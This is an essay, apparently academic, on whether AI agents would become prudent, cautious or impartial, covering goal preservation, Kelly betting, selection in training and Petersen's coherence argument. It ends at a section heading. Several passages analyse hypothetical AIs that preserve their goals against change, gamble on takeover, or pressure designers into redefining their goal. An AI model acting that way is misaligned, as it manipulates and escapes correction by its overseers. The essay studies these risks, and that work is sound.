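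This would end Hortense's conflict with herself, but hardly in the way an optimist would want, because an agent that protects its goals also protects any neglect they contain. On Monday she has no interest in learning to care about Tuesdays. A Tuesday self who shared her indifference and went to the operation without resisting would help her more. Similarly, on day 0 the hyperbolic agent would like to bind itself to wait for the 120, and it would do so by fixing the weights it has on day 0, which are far from neutral.

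Some philosophers deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to protect their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

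The argument is easiest to follow in the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she reconsiders this goal and drops it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She never seems to have failed at something she was trying to do, because nobody offered her cake on Monday and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday.

Many readers of Southan's forum post, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, thought they could identify the moment when an agent that fails to preserve its goal goes wrong. One of them adapted the paper's example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose interest overnight and never finish. This reader thought Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue and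 knowingly skips a step needed to make it blue.

Southan and colleagues anticipated this and called it the delay objection. They agree that an agent normally shouldn't deprive itself of means it will need later, so presumably Marian would be irrational to throw away her brush. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because losing the goal never leaves her with a goal she fails to achieve. The critic answers that it is irrational not to take the necessary means, whether or not any failure follows. That seems the better account of instrumental rationality. If Marian pours out the paint on Monday, she makes her mistake then, whether or not she still wants to paint the wall on Tuesday.

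Other commenters thought that the argument would fit only a myopic agent, one that looks no further than its next step. Suppose a machine can make 10 paperclips today in either of two ways, but the second will also turn it into a cake maker. If it counts only today's paperclips, it has no reason to prefer the first way. If it counts all the paperclips it will make over ten days, the first way yields 100 and the second yields 10. Southan replied that the argument does not depend on myopia, because an agent can look any distance ahead and still consider a goal's failure irrelevant on days when it will no longer have that goal.

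This reply works better for Ronya than for the paperclip machine. Ronya's goal gives her a way to fail and nothing to accumulate, so dropping it leaves her with no failures. The machine wants as many paperclips as possible. Even if it counts only those it makes while it still wants them, it gets 100 by keeping its goal and 10 by dropping it. It may never fail on any particular day, but an expected utility maximiser that gives up 90 paperclips for nothing in return has chosen badly by the standard it has when it chooses.

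The commenters also asked which goal an agent uses to evaluate its future. If it evaluates every future day by today's goal, it will resist changing that goal. If it evaluates each day by the goal it has that day, it has reason to switch at once to something very easy, such as a goal it has already met. One commenter pointed to work by Tom Everitt and colleagues that derives results like these. Southan accepted neither description. He said the paper doesn't predict that AIs will change their goals, and that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything, since the point is only to leave nothing unsatisfied.

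By then the disagreement was mostly about what it is to have a goal. One reader objected that a goal without the force of a desire is hardly a goal, and that someone who tells his boss he has a goal of finishing a report, but has no desire to finish it, is more or less lying. Southan acknowledged that he needed to say more about this and was writing another paper on it. A second reader thought the AIs worth fearing would care about their aims as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and so would not let anyone change those aims. He expected developers to build such AIs because humans are roughly like that, because nobody has a good plan for making very useful AIs that aren't, and because current systems already seem a bit like that.

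Southan found this plausible and conceded that preserving a goal usually helps to achieve it. He denied only that instrumental rationality forbids giving the goal up. His opponents can therefore keep most of their prediction if they defend it with evidence about how developers build AI. This dispute makes little difference to step 2. If agents can drop their goals without error, they can drop their concern for next year too. If they must keep their goals, an agent that never cared about next year has a reason not to start.

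### Would an AI see through the indifference?

An optimist could argue that prudence comes from insight rather than consistency. Most people who hear about Parfit's man conclude that the day of the week can't affect how bad a pain is. The forum essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that a fully rational version of the man would realise this and start to care about his future Tuesdays. In the same way, it argues, an AI vastly more intelligent than any human would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would change its aims.

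The argument assumes moral realism, the view that some things are worth pursuing whatever anyone happens to want. The author considers this about 85% likely and the orthogonality thesis roughly 50% likely. He expects insight to come with general intelligence. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, yet it also gave them the ability to reason, which they used to work out that Future Tuesday Indifference is irrational. An AI capable of taking over the world would have to master mathematics, and if it can discover such abstract truths, he sees no reason why it couldn't discover moral truths too.

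Some readers who share his moral realism reject the inference. One distinguished procedural rationality, which includes weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence, from substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to the reasons there are. On this view, the Tuesday man could be perfectly intelligent and still crazy. This reader compared possible beliefs to a spider's web with many separate clusters, each coherent and defensible. Reasoning moves a thinker along a strand towards a nearby cluster, but nothing marks the true cluster, so a thinker who starts in the wrong part of the web may never reach it. The author replied that reasoning can grasp truths that are new to the thinker, as well as put existing beliefs in order.

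Another reader said that the author had misread Parfit. The man knows what pain is like and knows that Tuesday is an arbitrary label, so more knowledge wouldn't help him. Parfit's point was that wanting such a thing is ridiculous even when the man's desires are consistent. The author set out to show that the orthogonality thesis is false, but already assumes this by assuming that a sufficiently intelligent agent must be rational in a sense that requires more than consistent desires.

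This objection succeeds against the essay's argument from instrumental rationality. An AI might still have the insight if developers build systems that respond to reasons as people do. One commenter pointed out that even without moral realism, humans tend to change their values when they understand certain facts better. For example, someone who vividly imagines living in slavery is less likely to support it. But he thought this depended on how the being was made.

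The comparison with humans is also weaker than it looks, because people never had Future Tuesday Indifference to reason their way out of. They dislike pain on every day of the week. Impatience is a fairer test because people do have that bias. Many of them understand compound interest and wish they saved more, but go on spending.

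## The gambler who must not go broke: does selection favour caution?

A casino offers a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A gambler can stake any share of her money on heads, and if she wins, she gets back double her stake. She can play as many rounds as she likes. If she values every unit of money equally, she will stake everything in every round, because each unit staked returns 1.2 units on average. Her preferences are consistent, but she goes broke the first time the coin lands tails, and her chance of surviving ten rounds is about 0.6%.

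So repeated bets can eliminate an agent that isn't vulnerable to money pumps. If reckless agents usually end up like this gambler, selection by outcomes could produce the caution that step 2 needs and that consistency doesn't provide.

### How much to stake

The gambler can avoid going broke by staking only part of her money each round. With average luck, five rounds give her three heads and two tails. If she starts with 100 and stakes half her money each time, she multiplies it by 1.5 three times and by 0.5 twice, and ends with about 84. If she stakes a fifth, the multipliers are 1.2 and 0.8, and she ends with about 111. The larger stake loses money even though the bet is favourable, because recovering from a 50% loss takes a 100% gain.

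Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. A gambler's expected log growth is the average logarithm of the factor by which a round multiplies her wealth. For a stake of 20%, it is 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about +0.020 a round. For a stake of 50%, it is 0.6 × ln 1.5 + 0.4 × ln 0.5, or about −0.034. In a long enough game, a gambler with positive log growth almost certainly gets rich, and one with negative log growth almost certainly loses nearly everything. The table shows what happens to a gambler who starts with 100.

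| Share staked | Rise in expected wealth per round | Expected log growth per round | Wealth after 60 heads and 40 tails | Expected wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | +0.015 | 450 | 724 |
| 20% | 4% | +0.020 | 749 | 5,050 |
| 50% | 10% | −0.034 | 3 | 1.4 million |
| 100% | 20% | ruin | 0 | 8.3 billion |

The last two columns differ so much because a few extremely lucky runs produce enormous fortunes, which raise the average. Almost no gambler who stakes half her money will make such a fortune.

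Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out the best share to stake. He imagined a gambler who learns baseball results over a private wire before the bookmakers do, but the wire is sometimes wrong. If the wire is right with probability q and the bets pay even money, the gambler's wealth grows fastest when he stakes 2q − 1 of it each time. For the casino's coin, this rule, known as the Kelly rule, gives 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20%. Kelly showed that a gambler who follows it will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead.

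Under the Kelly rule, a gambler can bet too little as well as too much. A gambler who starts with $100 and bets $1 a time can expect to win $60 over 300 rounds, according to *The Kelly Criterion*, an online introduction to the subject. With average luck, a gambler who followed the Kelly rule would turn the same $100 into about $42,000. A very cautious gambler would avoid going broke but would own a shrinking share of the money in the casino.

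Capable people don't reliably find the right amount of caution. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey gave 61 young, quantitatively trained people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin that they knew would land heads 60% of the time. About 30% of them lost everything, and selection would have removed those players if they had needed their winnings to enter another game.

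### Concave utility and risk aversion

A utility function is concave if each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. An agent with such a function is risk-averse: it prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected amount. The square-root agent is risk-averse, but not cautious enough to do well at the casino. It would stake about 38% of its wealth, and with average luck it would turn 100 into only about 111 after 100 rounds.

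An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth stakes exactly the Kelly share. It values every doubling equally, whether from 1 to 2 or from a million to two million, and treats having nothing as infinitely bad. Kelly said the logarithm appears only because wins and losses multiply, not because of how much the gambler values his money. Selection at the casino therefore favours agents that act as if they had logarithmic utility, whatever they want.

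The agent that stakes everything isn't necessarily making a mistake. If it wants the highest expected number of paperclips after 100 rounds, staking everything is its best plan, even though it will almost certainly end up with none. Kelly accepted that in a game with a fixed end, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune. An agent may therefore understand the Kelly rule and still have no reason to follow it.

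The Kelly rule is also not always very cautious. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, credits it with maximising the gambler's median wealth, but lists among its bad properties the extremely large bets it recommends when the short-term odds are very good. If a gambler has a 99% chance of winning an even-money bet, the rule is to stake 98% of his wealth, which he will lose about once in a hundred such bets.

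An agent's caution also depends on how much it already has. In the earlier choice between 40 paperclips for certain and a coin toss for 100 or none, a logarithmic agent with no other paperclips takes the 40, because the toss might leave it with nothing. If it already has 1,000, it prefers the toss. Selection of this kind makes agents careful about losses that are large compared with their wealth, and nearly indifferent to the risk of small ones. A very wealthy AI could therefore follow the Kelly rule and still gamble with amounts that seem huge to everyone else.

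### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if bets repeat, winnings compound, and the gambler can survive his losses. Kelly himself required that the gambler be able to reinvest his profits and vary his stake. His counterexample is a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This man should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return every week. Losing one week's dollar doesn't affect the next week's, so he will eventually get ahead of anyone who bets more carefully.

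Selection can also favour recklessness when a bet comes only once. Suppose 2,000 agents have 1 unit each. Half of them stake everything on a single toss of the casino's coin, with a separate toss for each agent, and the other half refuse to play. About 600 of the gamblers win, and together they own 1,200 units, while the agents who refused still own 1,000. An observer who looked only at the richest agents would conclude that recklessness is the better strategy. The observer would need to see further rounds to learn otherwise, and by assumption there are none.

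### Which investors survive

Economists have long hoped that markets would remove irrational firms and investors much as the coin removes gamblers. Blume and Easley review this idea, which Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman developed in the 1950s, in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). Firms that lose money disappear, so the survivors should look as if they maximised profit. Alchian himself claimed only that survivors do better than their rivals, and he compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners loaf.

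When profits depend on luck, even the simple version of the idea fails, in a way that favours caution. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm never keeps more than a certain amount in reserve, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that wanted the best chance of surviving would follow a different policy.

Early work by Blume and Easley on investors also supports the lesson of the casino. In their market, traders follow fixed rules for saving and for dividing their savings among assets. A trader who saves at least as large a share as anyone else, and divides those savings according to the true probabilities of the events on which the assets pay out, ends up with all the wealth. A patient trader with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs would behave this way. Rational traders with a different attitude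 to risk can lose their money to traders whose rules make no sense.

But the result changes when the traders choose their own savings and markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that survival then depends only on how patient the traders are and how accurate their beliefs are, and not on their attitudes to risk.

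This result differs from the casino's because the traders here can insure one another. If two traders are equally patient and hold the same beliefs, they will trade until the ratio between what an extra unit is worth to one and what it is worth to the other is the same in every possible future. Neither can then be starving while the other is rich, even if one is much more cautious. The model also assumes that every trader is risk-averse to some degree, so it doesn't show that a gambler who stakes everything would survive. It shows that once agents are cautious enough to insure themselves, a market may not tend to make them more cautious.

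The result offers more support for temporal neutrality, the other half of prudence. When traders have equally accurate beliefs, the less patient one consumes more now and saves less, so his share of the wealth gradually shrinks toward zero. The agent that discounted the future by 5% a day kept up with a neutral one only because both reinvested everything instead of spending part of their wealth.

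Accurate beliefs matter as much as patience, because a gambler with the right attitude to risk can still go broke through overconfidence. Suppose she follows the Kelly rule but thinks the casino's coin lands heads 80% of the time. She then stakes 60% of her wealth, and her expected log growth is about −0.085 a round, which is worse than that of the gambler who stakes half.

Real markets are incomplete, because nobody can buy insurance against everything. Blume and Easley found that in incomplete markets, attitudes to risk can matter again, but irrational traders may survive while rational ones do not. For example, optimists may bid up the price of an asset so far that rational traders decide to spend more now and save less. Although this is the best choice by the rational traders' own standards, it eventually drives them out of the market.

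### Risks that everyone shares

Selection also acts differently on risks that each individual faces separately than on risks that the whole population faces at once, a distinction the economist Arthur Robson analysed.

We can see why by applying the casino's numbers to an imaginary species in which each animal has a 60% chance of being lucky. Reckless animals leave two offspring if they are lucky and none if they aren't. Cautious animals leave an average of 1.2 if they are lucky and 0.8 if they aren't. If each animal's luck is independent, 1,000 reckless animals leave about 1,200 offspring and 1,000 cautious ones leave about 1,040. Recklessness therefore spreads, even though many reckless animals leave no descendants.

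If all the animals instead face the same weather, the reckless type doubles in every good year and dies out in the first bad one. The cautious type shrinks in bad years but grows by about 2% a year in the long run. Natural selection therefore favours caution about droughts and epidemics in a way that it doesn't for misfortunes that strike animals individually.

The same difference applies to an AI model, which can have thousands of copies at work. If each copy gambles on a separate task, the failures average out, and a developer who keeps the model with the best average results may keep a reckless one. If all the copies make the same bet at once, one loss can eliminate the model. The pressure towards caution therefore depends on how closely the copies' risks are linked, which an individual copy would have trouble working out from its own experience.

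### Does AI training select for caution?

An AI system that fails in training usually gets another try, unlike a gambler who goes broke. In reinforcement learning, a common method of training AI agents, developers let a system attempt many tasks, score each attempt, and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. By the end of training, the system has typically failed many times.

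That makes it more like the man with one dollar a week than the gambler at the casino. Suppose a system can do a task by a safe method that always scores 0.5, or by a risky method that scores 1 60% of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky method has the higher average, 0.6, so training will tend to favour it. A zero doesn't carry over to later attempts, and the system can try again.

Developers can change this by changing the scores. If they give the risky method's failures a score of −10 instead of 0, its average falls to −3.4 and training favours the safe method. Unlike selection by ruin, penalties can teach a system to avoid a disaster without a real one having to happen. But the caution comes from the penalty, so the system learns to be careful about the failures its developers thought to penalise and could detect.

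Training a system in the casino itself would not necessarily make it cautious. If developers let it play 100 rounds and score it by its final wealth, staking everything each round still gives the highest expected score. Scoring it by the logarithm of its final wealth would favour the Kelly rule instead. In practice, the choice of score might matter less. A system that staked everything would almost certainly go broke in every observed attempt, since its chance of winning 100 times in a row is less than one in a billion trillion. Training on a realistic number of attempts would therefore push it towards smaller stakes even if it were scored on plain wealth.

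Developers and customers also abandon whole systems, which is closer to the gambler's ruin. A company may withdraw an AI agent that deletes a client's records, and other companies may become wary of similar agents. This selects to some extent for AI systems that avoid conspicuous disasters, at least where people can trace the disaster to the system and have time to replace it. But a developer can instead fix the one fault and keep everything else, including the system's general attitude to risk.

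This selection pressure does not act on choices that an agent can make only once, such as an attempt at takeover. A system might carry over caution that it learned on ordinary tasks, but that would depend on how its habits generalise, not on selection for caution in such choices.

### Would almost any goal make an agent cautious?

Agents might be cautious even without selection if caution helped them achieve almost any goal, as Bostrom thinks survival and resources do. Gallow tests claims of this kind with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires nobody knows. He represents her desires by giving a random number to each "world", a complete way that history might go. No world is therefore likely to please her more than any other, and her view of one world reveals nothing about her view of the rest. He then assumes that she maximises expected utility and asks which choices she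 will probably make.

If Sia has only two options, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. So if her only options are to stake everything on the casino's coin or walk away, she is as likely to choose one as the other. She needn't care about money, and may, for example, like worlds in which people toss coins.

With three or more options, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Gallow proves this for cases where the utilities of worlds are drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve). An option's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and an average of many random numbers tends to fall near the middle. An option that is certain to lead to a single world has nothing to average, so its expected utility is more likely to be extremely high or extremely low. Sia chooses the option with the highest expected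 utility, so she more often chooses one that leaves less to chance. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's example with three options, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

This bias resembles caution, but Sia doesn't give up expected gain to avoid a loss. She always takes the option with the highest expected utility, and an option that is certain to destroy everything leaves very little to chance. Gallow points out that if Sia is a new and disruptive kind of agent, her death may make the future more predictable than her survival would. He also doubts that the bias would lead her to exterminate people. A world without humans might be easier to predict, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded.

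Gallow's second bias is towards choices that keep later choices open. Suppose Sia can take one of five prizes, and a different prize is offered each day. She must either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. Only one of her five possible plans is to take the first day's prize, so there is an 80% chance that she will wait on the first day.

Keeping options open is often a sensible precaution, but in one of Gallow's examples it makes an agent likely to risk death. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Far more plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option, so if everything else is equal she will probably play. An agent that played ten rounds would have about a 16% chance of surviving.

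The third bias he describes, towards preserving desires, arises in a similar way. Suppose Sia will later choose between A and B, and changing her desires now would make her choose A. She then compares the world in which she changes her desires and gets A with the better of two others, in which she keeps her desires and gets either A or B. Since all three worlds have random values, there is a two-in-three chance that she will prefer to keep her desires. If those desires make her reckless, she would therefore still tend to preserve them.

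Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which are survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's fear that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. They are equally weak support for the hope that it would be cautious by default.

When Gallow posted a draft of the paper online, one commenter objected that his results compare complete plans, whereas Bostrom's claim is about what most good plans have in common. Any two plans might be equally likely to beat each other even if nearly all the best ones began by improving technology. The commenter described a world of 1,000 numbers, which an agent can change by 0.01 at a time, or by 0.1 after improving its technology, and expected most agents to improve their technology first. Gallow replied that he didn't know what would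 happen, because technology would bring more choices but also more uncertainty. The commenter answered that the example could be set up to remove both effects.

The commenter's example depends on another objection from the same discussion, that similar worlds should have similar values. If each possible history's value is independent of the others, an agent gains nothing from being able to change the numbers faster, because its slower plans lead to just as many histories with equally random values. If similar histories have similar values, a slow agent can reach only a cluster of worlds that it likes about equally, while a fast one has much more to choose from. Most goals that people can describe give similar histories similar values. Someone who wants paperclips, for example, will be almost as happy with 999 as with 1,000. That makes Bostrom's claim about resources more plausible than Gallow's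 results suggest, though it doesn't show how much risk an agent should accept to get them.

Another commenter rejected drawing desires at random. In his view, the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that actual training produces, and it is far from obvious that training produces dangerous goals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne likewise think it is an open question how strong instrumental convergence arguments are, and Gallow himself calls for empirical work on what AI systems will want. Researchers studying caution would investigate whether a system's training punished one large loss more heavily than many small losses adding up to the same amount.

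## A machine that must learn its goals: from prudence to impartiality

According to step 3, an agent that came to care about its whole future would then come to care about others too. Philosophers tried to defend this claim about people long before anyone applied it to machines.

### From one's future self to other people

Nagel (1970), in *The possibility of altruism*, starts from prudence. Suppose a woman knows that she will have toothache next month unless she sees a dentist now. She has a reason to go even if she feels no urge to. In Nagel's view, this is because the present is merely one time among others, so next month's pain is as real as today's. He then argues that she is likewise merely one person among others, so a stranger's toothache is as real as her own and gives her a reason to help. Nagel considers this a requirement of practical reason rather than a matter of sympathy, so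 it would apply to a cold person as much as to a kind one.

As Korsgaard summarises the argument, anything that is good for one person must also be good absolutely, so everyone has a reason to care about it. Nagel thought that anyone who rejected this was implicitly committed to a form of solipsism, the view that only one's own experiences are real. He later abandoned the argument, but Thomas tries to revive it in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*.

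An egoist can reply that he knows strangers feel pain just as he does, but their pain gives him no reason to act. A superintelligence could say the same. It would probably have very accurate beliefs about what people feel, and those beliefs would be as useful for manipulating people as for helping them.

The standard objection to Nagel is that a benefit to someone else doesn't compensate a person for her own loss. Suppose the woman gives up 1 unit of pleasure on Monday and gets 3 on Friday. Her later gain makes up for her loss. If a stranger gets the 3 units instead, the total is the same, but she isn't compensated. Petersen quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who called the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental" and could not see how to prove that a rational person should ignore it.

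In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) found it as certain as any axiom of arithmetic that he should treat others as he thought they ought to treat him. But he found it just as reasonable to aim at his own happiness. He concluded that where the two conflict, practical reason is "divided against itself" and the choice must depend on non-rational impulses. If he was right, a fully rational agent could be either selfish or impartial.

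Nagel's comparison between times and persons can also lead away from impartiality. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined the Self-interest Theory, on which each person should do what is best for himself, giving equal weight to every part of his future. This theory is neutral between times but not between people. Parfit argued that this mixture is unstable, because if a reason can have force for only one person, it can also have force at only one time. He thought that only morality and the Present-aim Theory treat "I" and "now" alike. On the Present-aim Theory, a person has most reason to do whatever best fulfils his present desires, as long as those desires are not irrational.

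So an egoist who accepts the comparison can become consistent either by caring about everyone or by caring less about his own future. Anyone who relies on step 3 has to explain why a prudent agent would become impartial instead of giving up its prudence.

The paperclip maximiser doesn't need to do either. It cares about paperclips, no matter who makes them or when. It already regards itself as one paperclip maker among others, but it has no interest in what anyone else wants. Nagel's argument is aimed at agents whose goals favour themselves, and this agent's goal doesn't refer to the agent.

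### Petersen's argument for machines

Petersen thinks Sidgwick's objection is weaker for software than for people. His argument has six premises. He believes Bostrom already accepts the first five, and he adds the sixth himself.

1. A final goal of any complexity is underspecified when the machine starts out.
2. The machine must therefore learn what its final goal is.
3. It learns this by seeking coherence among its beliefs, goals and plans.
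4. A coherent machine must agree with its future selves.
5. For software, "future selves" includes every successor that carries on the same goal.
6. Coherence also runs back to the machine's designers, and through them to other people.

Even the goal "make paperclips" is underspecified. Programmers would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long, snaps at the first touch, or exists only in a simulation. If they showed the machine a sample and told it to make more like it, they would still have to explain what counts as similar. They would also have to decide whether a paperclip must have some chance of clipping paper, which is the important question for safety. If it must, a machine that turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips would have failed to achieve its goal.

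It is hard to see how a machine could learn its final goals. If it revises a final goal for a reason, the reason must come from a further standard, and that standard was its real final goal. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and doesn't count as learning. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. Yet people do seem to learn what they want. Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value good cheer more than money, and we think he is better for it. One explanation is that he always had the vague goal of being happy and gradually found out what it involved. Specificationism is the view that people can reason about their ends in this way.

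Petersen proposes coherence as the standard for this kind of learning. A goal that both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres is incoherent, so the machine has to change it. If the machine discovers that some metal doesn't exist, it has to drop the aim of making paperclips from it. Petersen hopes to escape the dilemma this way because he thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide a machine's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

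His model is a proposal by the researcher Daniel Dewey, which Bostrom also favours. The machine considers many possible utility functions, gives each a probability of being the right one, and chooses the action with the highest weighted average utility. Uncertainty about its goal makes the machine more careful, but only to a limited extent. Suppose it is 60% sure that only usable paperclips count and 40% sure that any bent wire does. Making 100 usable clips scores 100 either way, while making 200 useless bits of bent wire scores 0.4 × 200, or 80, so the machine makes the clips. But if it could make 300 useless bits from the same materials, they would score 120, and it would make those instead.

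A coherent machine also needs its future selves to continue its plans. Otherwise it is in the position of Hortense, who had to hire thugs to get herself to surgery. For a person, "future self" is fairly clear because each of us has one body. But a program can split into two copies, and there may be no fact about which is the original. Petersen therefore groups agents by their goals, using Bostrom's term "teleological thread" for a series of agents that carry on the same goal. A machine that wants paperclips has no reason to care whether a later version of itself or a separate descendant makes them. Within the thread, Sidgwick's objection loses its force, because there is no sharp line between the agent that makes a sacrifice and the one that benefits.

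Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the machine's past. The machine directs its successors towards its own goal, and it can see that its designers directed it towards theirs. By working out why people want paperclips, it learns to make useful ones. Its designer might be a mad scientist who plans to turn everything and everyone into paperclips as revenge on her first boss, at an office supply store. Even then, other people's goals shaped hers, so Petersen expects the machine to take those into account too. It ends up looking for coherence among everybody's goals, which he thinks "plausibly just is ethical reasoning".

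Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. He makes an exception for simple goals. Designers might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size so precisely that the machine has nothing left to learn about its goal. He is inclined to doubt that a superintelligence could have such a goal, but if it could, he says, "we would still be in serious trouble".

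We can get a similar figure by giving each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true and treating them as independent. The chance that all six are true is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each, it would be about 53%. If five premises have an 80% chance but the sixth has only 30%, it falls to about 10%. If the premises tend to be true or false together, the chance that all six are true is higher than this method suggests.

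### What coherence leaves open

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, considers how designers could get a machine to learn friendly goals, rather than arguing that it would probably learn them anyway. He calls his earlier paper the best comfort he could offer in reply to Bostrom, though "pretty cold" comfort.

He now says that an agent can't seek coherence purely for its own sake. It must already want something, such as food or images of paperclips, for its other goals to fit with. Two machines that start with different wants could therefore both become perfectly coherent and still disagree, and one of them might resemble Gibbard's coherent Caligula.

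Coherence may also not determine how much each want should count. Petersen gives the example of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen imagines that Raiffa scored each university for research, comfort and culture, and then gave each criterion a weight.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
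|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

Both sets of weights give a consistent ranking, but they rank different universities first. Petersen thinks some weights really are better for Raiffa than others, because they serve his happiness better. A machine that has to weigh paperclips against human welfare may have no further aim by which to choose between weights. It could give human welfare a weight of zero and be just as consistent.

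Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, reports Armstrong's suggestion to picture a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals and ask where such paths can end. The starting point matters a great deal if they can end almost anywhere, and not at all if they all end at the same place. There might also be a moderate number of possible endpoints, some good for people and some bad. Petersen needs nearly all the paths that begin with a complex goal to end somewhere good for people. His premises give reasons to expect the goal to change, but much less reason to expect it to end up there.

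Learning may still protect people for a while. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to promote whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. Until it knows what the envelope contains, it has little reason to harm anyone, because harming people would probably violate those values. But this protection depends on the machine's guess about the contents. If it opened the envelope and found only an instruction to make paperclips, it would no longer have a reason to hold back. Bostrom says this kind of learning changes the machine's beliefs about its goal but not the goal itself.

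A machine that learns its goals may be able to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes such an agent as selecting the values it will come to have. Petersen worries about what he calls "thinkful wishing", in which an agent changes what it wants to match what it can easily get, as people do when they decide that grapes they can't reach are probably sour.

Suppose a machine thinks there is a 50% chance that only usable paperclips count toward its goal and a 50% chance that any piece of bent wire counts. It can make either 100 usable paperclips or 10,000 pieces of bent wire. If it asks its designers and they answer honestly, its expected score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10,000, or 5,050. If it can pressure them into saying that any bent wire counts, and it treats their answer as final, it can expect 10,000. The machine has a reason to manipulate people because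 it has to learn its goal from them. Designers could tell it to ignore answers it got by pressuring them, but they would have to define pressure, which is at least as hard as defining a paperclip.

Petersen's own proposal is to reward a machine for many simple things at once. If the designers want it to promote happiness, they might reward it for signs such as smiles, laughter, dancing, people's own reports and a lack of coercion. All of these together would be hard to fake, so the machine might work out that they have a common cause and start to pursue that. Petersen admits that nobody knows the right mixture, and finding it by trial and error would be dangerous because a superintelligence's first error may leave no chance to try again.

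### Copies and strangers

Even if coherence works as Petersen hopes, caring for one's successors is very different from caring for other people. A paperclip maximiser would give its wire to a copy that could make more clips from it, but not to a machine that would make staples, because its only goal is to make paperclips.

The same problem arises within a single human life. The chapter *Nagel's Internalism* points out that someone can remain the same person while changing her mind about important matters, so her later interests may differ from her present ones. Parfit quotes Nagel's example of a man who now values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. He might treat both sets of values as preferences that deserve some weight, or he might consider his future values worthless and refuse to do anything for them. If he can reasonably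 refuse to help his own future self, a machine would need an additional reason to help a stranger whose goals it doesn't share.

Petersen replies that a machine still learning its goal can't yet tell who shares it. At that stage there are no definite threads, just "a lot of goals". But a machine can be unsure about some details of its goal, such as whether C-clamps count as paperclips, and still be certain that the goal has nothing to do with a stranger's grief. The argument works only if the machine's uncertainty extends to human welfare in general, and its designers would have to ensure that it did.

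### Why serve the designers' goals?

The step from successors back to designers is Petersen's own addition, and it seems the weakest of the six. A machine may know exactly why its designers built it, but it can learn its goal from their intentions only if its goal is to do what they intended.

People don't usually adopt the purpose they were made for. Petersen notes in his later paper that evolution shaped humans to reproduce, through rewards for eating, having sex and caring for young, but he doesn't conclude that reproduction is our one true final goal. People who learn about evolution don't feel obliged to give up contraception. Parents, unlike evolution, have intentions, but a farmer's son who knows his parents had him to take over the farm may still decide to become a dentist.

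It isn't even clear that people have reason to serve their own past goals. Parfit imagines spending fifty years trying to save Venice and making regular payments to a fund. Throughout those years, he most wants Venice to survive and to be one of the people who saved it. Then he becomes enthralled by something else and stops caring. If his desires count equally no matter when he has them, and lasting desires count for more, it might be irrational for him to stop paying. Parfit thinks this may embarrass defenders of the Self-interest Theory. Temporal neutrality, as step 2 uses the term, covers only the future, so a prudent agent could stop paying at once. A machine could set aside its designers' desires even more easily, because it never had them.

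Designers could supply the missing reason by giving the machine the goal of finding out what they meant and doing it. It would then respect their intentions mainly because they had succeeded in building it to do so, with coherence contributing little. If the mad scientist built such a machine, it would also carry out her intentions, which would endanger everyone else. To protect them, the machine would need a reason to look beyond her wishes to those of the people who influenced her. Petersen argues that there are no sharp lines between her goals and theirs, but they plainly don't share her goal of turning everyone into paperclips.

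### Understanding morality without caring about it

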